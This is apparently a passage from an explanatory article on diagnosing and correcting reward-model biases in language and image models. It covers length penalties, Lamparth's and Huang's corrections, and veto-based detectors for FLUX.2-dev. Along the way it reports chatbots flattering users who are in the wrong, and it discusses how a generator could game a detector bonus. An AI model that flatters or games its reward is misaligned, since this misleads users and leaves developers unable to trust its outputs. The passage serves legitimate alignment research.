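A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would call the penalty a success. The control runs, which had no penalty, left trivia accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the damage must have come from the penalty rather than from preference tuning in general. The team thinks the penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to score lower, so the model learns to sound more certain.

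The evidence for the damage is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Stated confidence rose by 4 percentage points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the overconfidence comes from the loss of accuracy. A preference for confident wording doesn't obviously make a model worse at trivia. The team acknowledges that it did not test whether confidence had gained influence on the reward, or whether the model refused more questions. The size of the loss is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy under the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%. Tuning without a penalty had added only 12 tokens to the average answer, so the penalty may have been much stronger than the bias it was meant to correct.

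### A correction that passed its own test

In another experiment, Lamparth and colleagues applied Huang and colleagues' correction for length bias to five reward models. The correction fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. Each model then selected the best of 64 answers to every prompt.

Judged on all the answers to general requests together, the correction worked. The correlation between score and length, ignoring its sign, fell from an average of 0.316 to 0.037. But choosing the best of 64 only ever compares answers to the same prompt, and there the correlations looked quite different:

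| Reward model | General requests, before | General requests, after | Maths problems, before | Maths problems, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.297 | 0.015 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.146 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | 0.134 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | 0.074 |

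After the correction, three of the four newer reward models (all but DeBERTa) depended more strongly on length when judging general requests, and now favoured short answers. On maths problems, all four depended more strongly on length but favoured long answers.

The likely reason is that prompts differ in the length and scores of their answers. If requests that need long answers also tend to get high scores, length correlates with score across prompts even when it hardly affects the score among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the overall trend then penalises the longer answers to each prompt. In maths, hard problems may get long answers with low scores, and subtracting that trend would give longer answers a bonus.

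The correction had a mixed effect on quality. In comparisons that adjusted for length, the answers chosen after it did slightly worse than those chosen before it for two reward models, slightly better for two, and about the same for one. The largest change was in maths, where AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices fell from 71.5% correct to 67.9%.

Fein's probe-based correction moved the correlation within prompts towards zero for all five models on general requests, and improved the choices of four of them. However, Lamparth and Fein developed that method, and they tested Huang's correction at only one, untuned setting. The comparison therefore supports the claim that a correction can pass one test and fail another more strongly than the claim that their method is better.

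### Length and flattery

Length also correlates with one kind of sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight chatbots to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after allowing for differences between chatbots and between posts. A reward that favours short answers could therefore also favour this kind of sycophancy.

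The training runs didn't show this substitution. The length penalty caused no significant change in how often the model abandoned a correct answer after the user objected. Abandoning a correct answer is a different kind of sycophancy from siding with someone in a quarrel, so the result doesn't rule out substitution. The two features are correlated in ordinary replies, which is a condition for substitution but doesn't show that it occurred.

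In a survey of 30 published works on correcting biases, Lamparth and colleagues found none that reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve showed that the tuned model or the selected answers had improved, but did not adequately track other undesirable features. The team recommends testing each correction with at least two different starting models and always reporting correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy.

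### Turning visible habits into detectors

Arena, the site where visitors compare models, also trains image generators and has used their visible habits to design repairs. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) first tuned the generator FLUX.2-dev on a reward that combined a preference model trained on about 5 million Arena votes, a checklist of what the prompt asked for, and a checklist of unwanted additions. The second checklist applied only to prompts that left little room for invention.

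The team then examined 205 of the tuned model's failures and found two recurring problems. The model added garbled text that nobody had asked for, for instance on a napkin, and it made photorealistic pictures when the prompt asked for a cartoon or a storybook illustration. Reward models trained on more votes led to better pictures overall, but the generator tuned with all 5 million votes still had both problems.

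For each habit, the team wrote a question for a vision-language model. Garbled text is wrong in almost any picture, so that detector takes one image at a time. Excessive photorealism is harder to judge from a single image, because an illustration can have realistic light and still be an illustration. The second detector therefore also takes the untuned model's image for the same prompt and reports which of the two is more photorealistic. The untuned model's image serves as a baseline, so photorealism that was already there before tuning isn't counted as drift. This detector runs only when the prompt asks for a style other than photography.

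Detectors act as vetoes on the preference reward:

new preference score = s − v × max(s, 0)

Here s is the picture's preference score relative to the average, and v is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. A faulty picture with a score of 1.2 drops to 0, while one with a score of −0.5 stays at −0.5. A picture without faults keeps its score.

If passing the detectors earned a bonus, the generator could exploit it by leaving every shop sign blank, since the easiest way to avoid garbled text is to write none. Under the veto, a dull picture can't outrank an attractive but faulty one just by having no faults. In the team's comparison, an LLM judge preferred pictures from the model trained with vetoes to the untuned model's 63.5% of the time, compared with 52.6% for the model trained with a bonus.

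### What the 69 points measure

The final version of FLUX.2-dev scored 1202 on Arena's leaderboard, 69 points above the untuned model. On the usual scale for such ratings, it would win about 60% of votes against the untuned model.

Most of the gain came before the team added any detectors. The first tuned model scored 1190, and the later gain of 12 points is within the final score's margin of error (±13). The final model also averages the weights of two models, one trained with detectors and one without, so the averaging could account for the difference.

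A better test compares those two models before averaging. The LLM judge preferred the model without detectors to the untuned one 64.2% of the time, and the model with detectors 63.5% of the time. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, both figures were 56.3%. The detectors made no measurable difference to overall quality, although each figure comes from a single training run.

The detectors, however, were meant to reduce garbled text and unwanted photorealism, not to raise overall quality. The direct test would be to count these failures with and without the detectors, but Ban and colleagues report no such counts. The closest figure is that clean text accounted for 9% of the wins of the model with detectors and 3% of the wins of the model without them, which suggests that the text detector helped. The leaderboard is a particularly poor test for photorealism, because if its voters like photorealistic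 pictures, a successful repair could lower the model's score.

Even a large drop in both habits wouldn't show that the preference reward had caused them, since a veto also discourages habits from other sources. The team has already tuned one copy of FLUX.2-dev on the preference reward alone and another on the checklist of requested content alone. Counting garbled text in both copies and in the untuned model would help identify the cause by showing which reward makes it more common.

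The same recipe produced no clear habits of this kind in a second generator, Ideogram 4, so the team added no detectors there. That fits the argument that the starting model helps determine which habits appear. But the team had also rewarded Ideogram 4 for writing requested text correctly, which may have helped prevent garbled text.

### Repairs that work for the wrong reason

A habit may disappear after a repair even though the diagnosis was wrong. Suppose the developers wrongly blame the storage tips on a bias towards long recipes, and their correction happens to halve all the differences between the reward model's scores. This has the same effect as doubling β, and the share of recipes with tips falls from 17% to about 4%. The reward model still ranks every pair of recipes as before, so its accuracy on a benchmark doesn't change. The developers would probably conclude that length had been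 the problem.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of the scores before and after a correction, which would reveal this mistake. Counting how often unrelated habits appear would also reveal it, because a smaller spread weakens all of them. If the developers had halved only the bonus for tips, the tips would also have fallen to 4%, but unrelated habits would not have changed.

Developers need different controls to rule out other wrong explanations. Two training runs can differ by chance, so developers should repeat the tuning several times without the repair. Extra training may help whatever its content, so they should also compare the repair with training on an equal amount of ordinary data, as He and colleagues did.

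To separate the effects of removing the goblin reward and filtering the data, OpenAI would need four versions of the next model: one with neither change, one without the reward, one with filtered data, and one with both. It should count mentions of gnomes as well as goblins in each version. Restoring the reward at half strength and then at full strength would be an even more convincing test, because goblin mentions should return in two steps.

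Retraining a large model this many times is expensive, so a cheaper first test is one that needs no training, like the one Shapira and colleagues used for sycophancy. Developers can sample many answers from the untuned model, pick the best with and without the suspected reward, and compare how often the habit appears in the picks. This works only for habits the untuned model already shows fairly often. If it mentions goblins in one answer out of 10,000, a set of 64 answers will contain a goblin less than 1% of the time, so there will rarely be one to pick.
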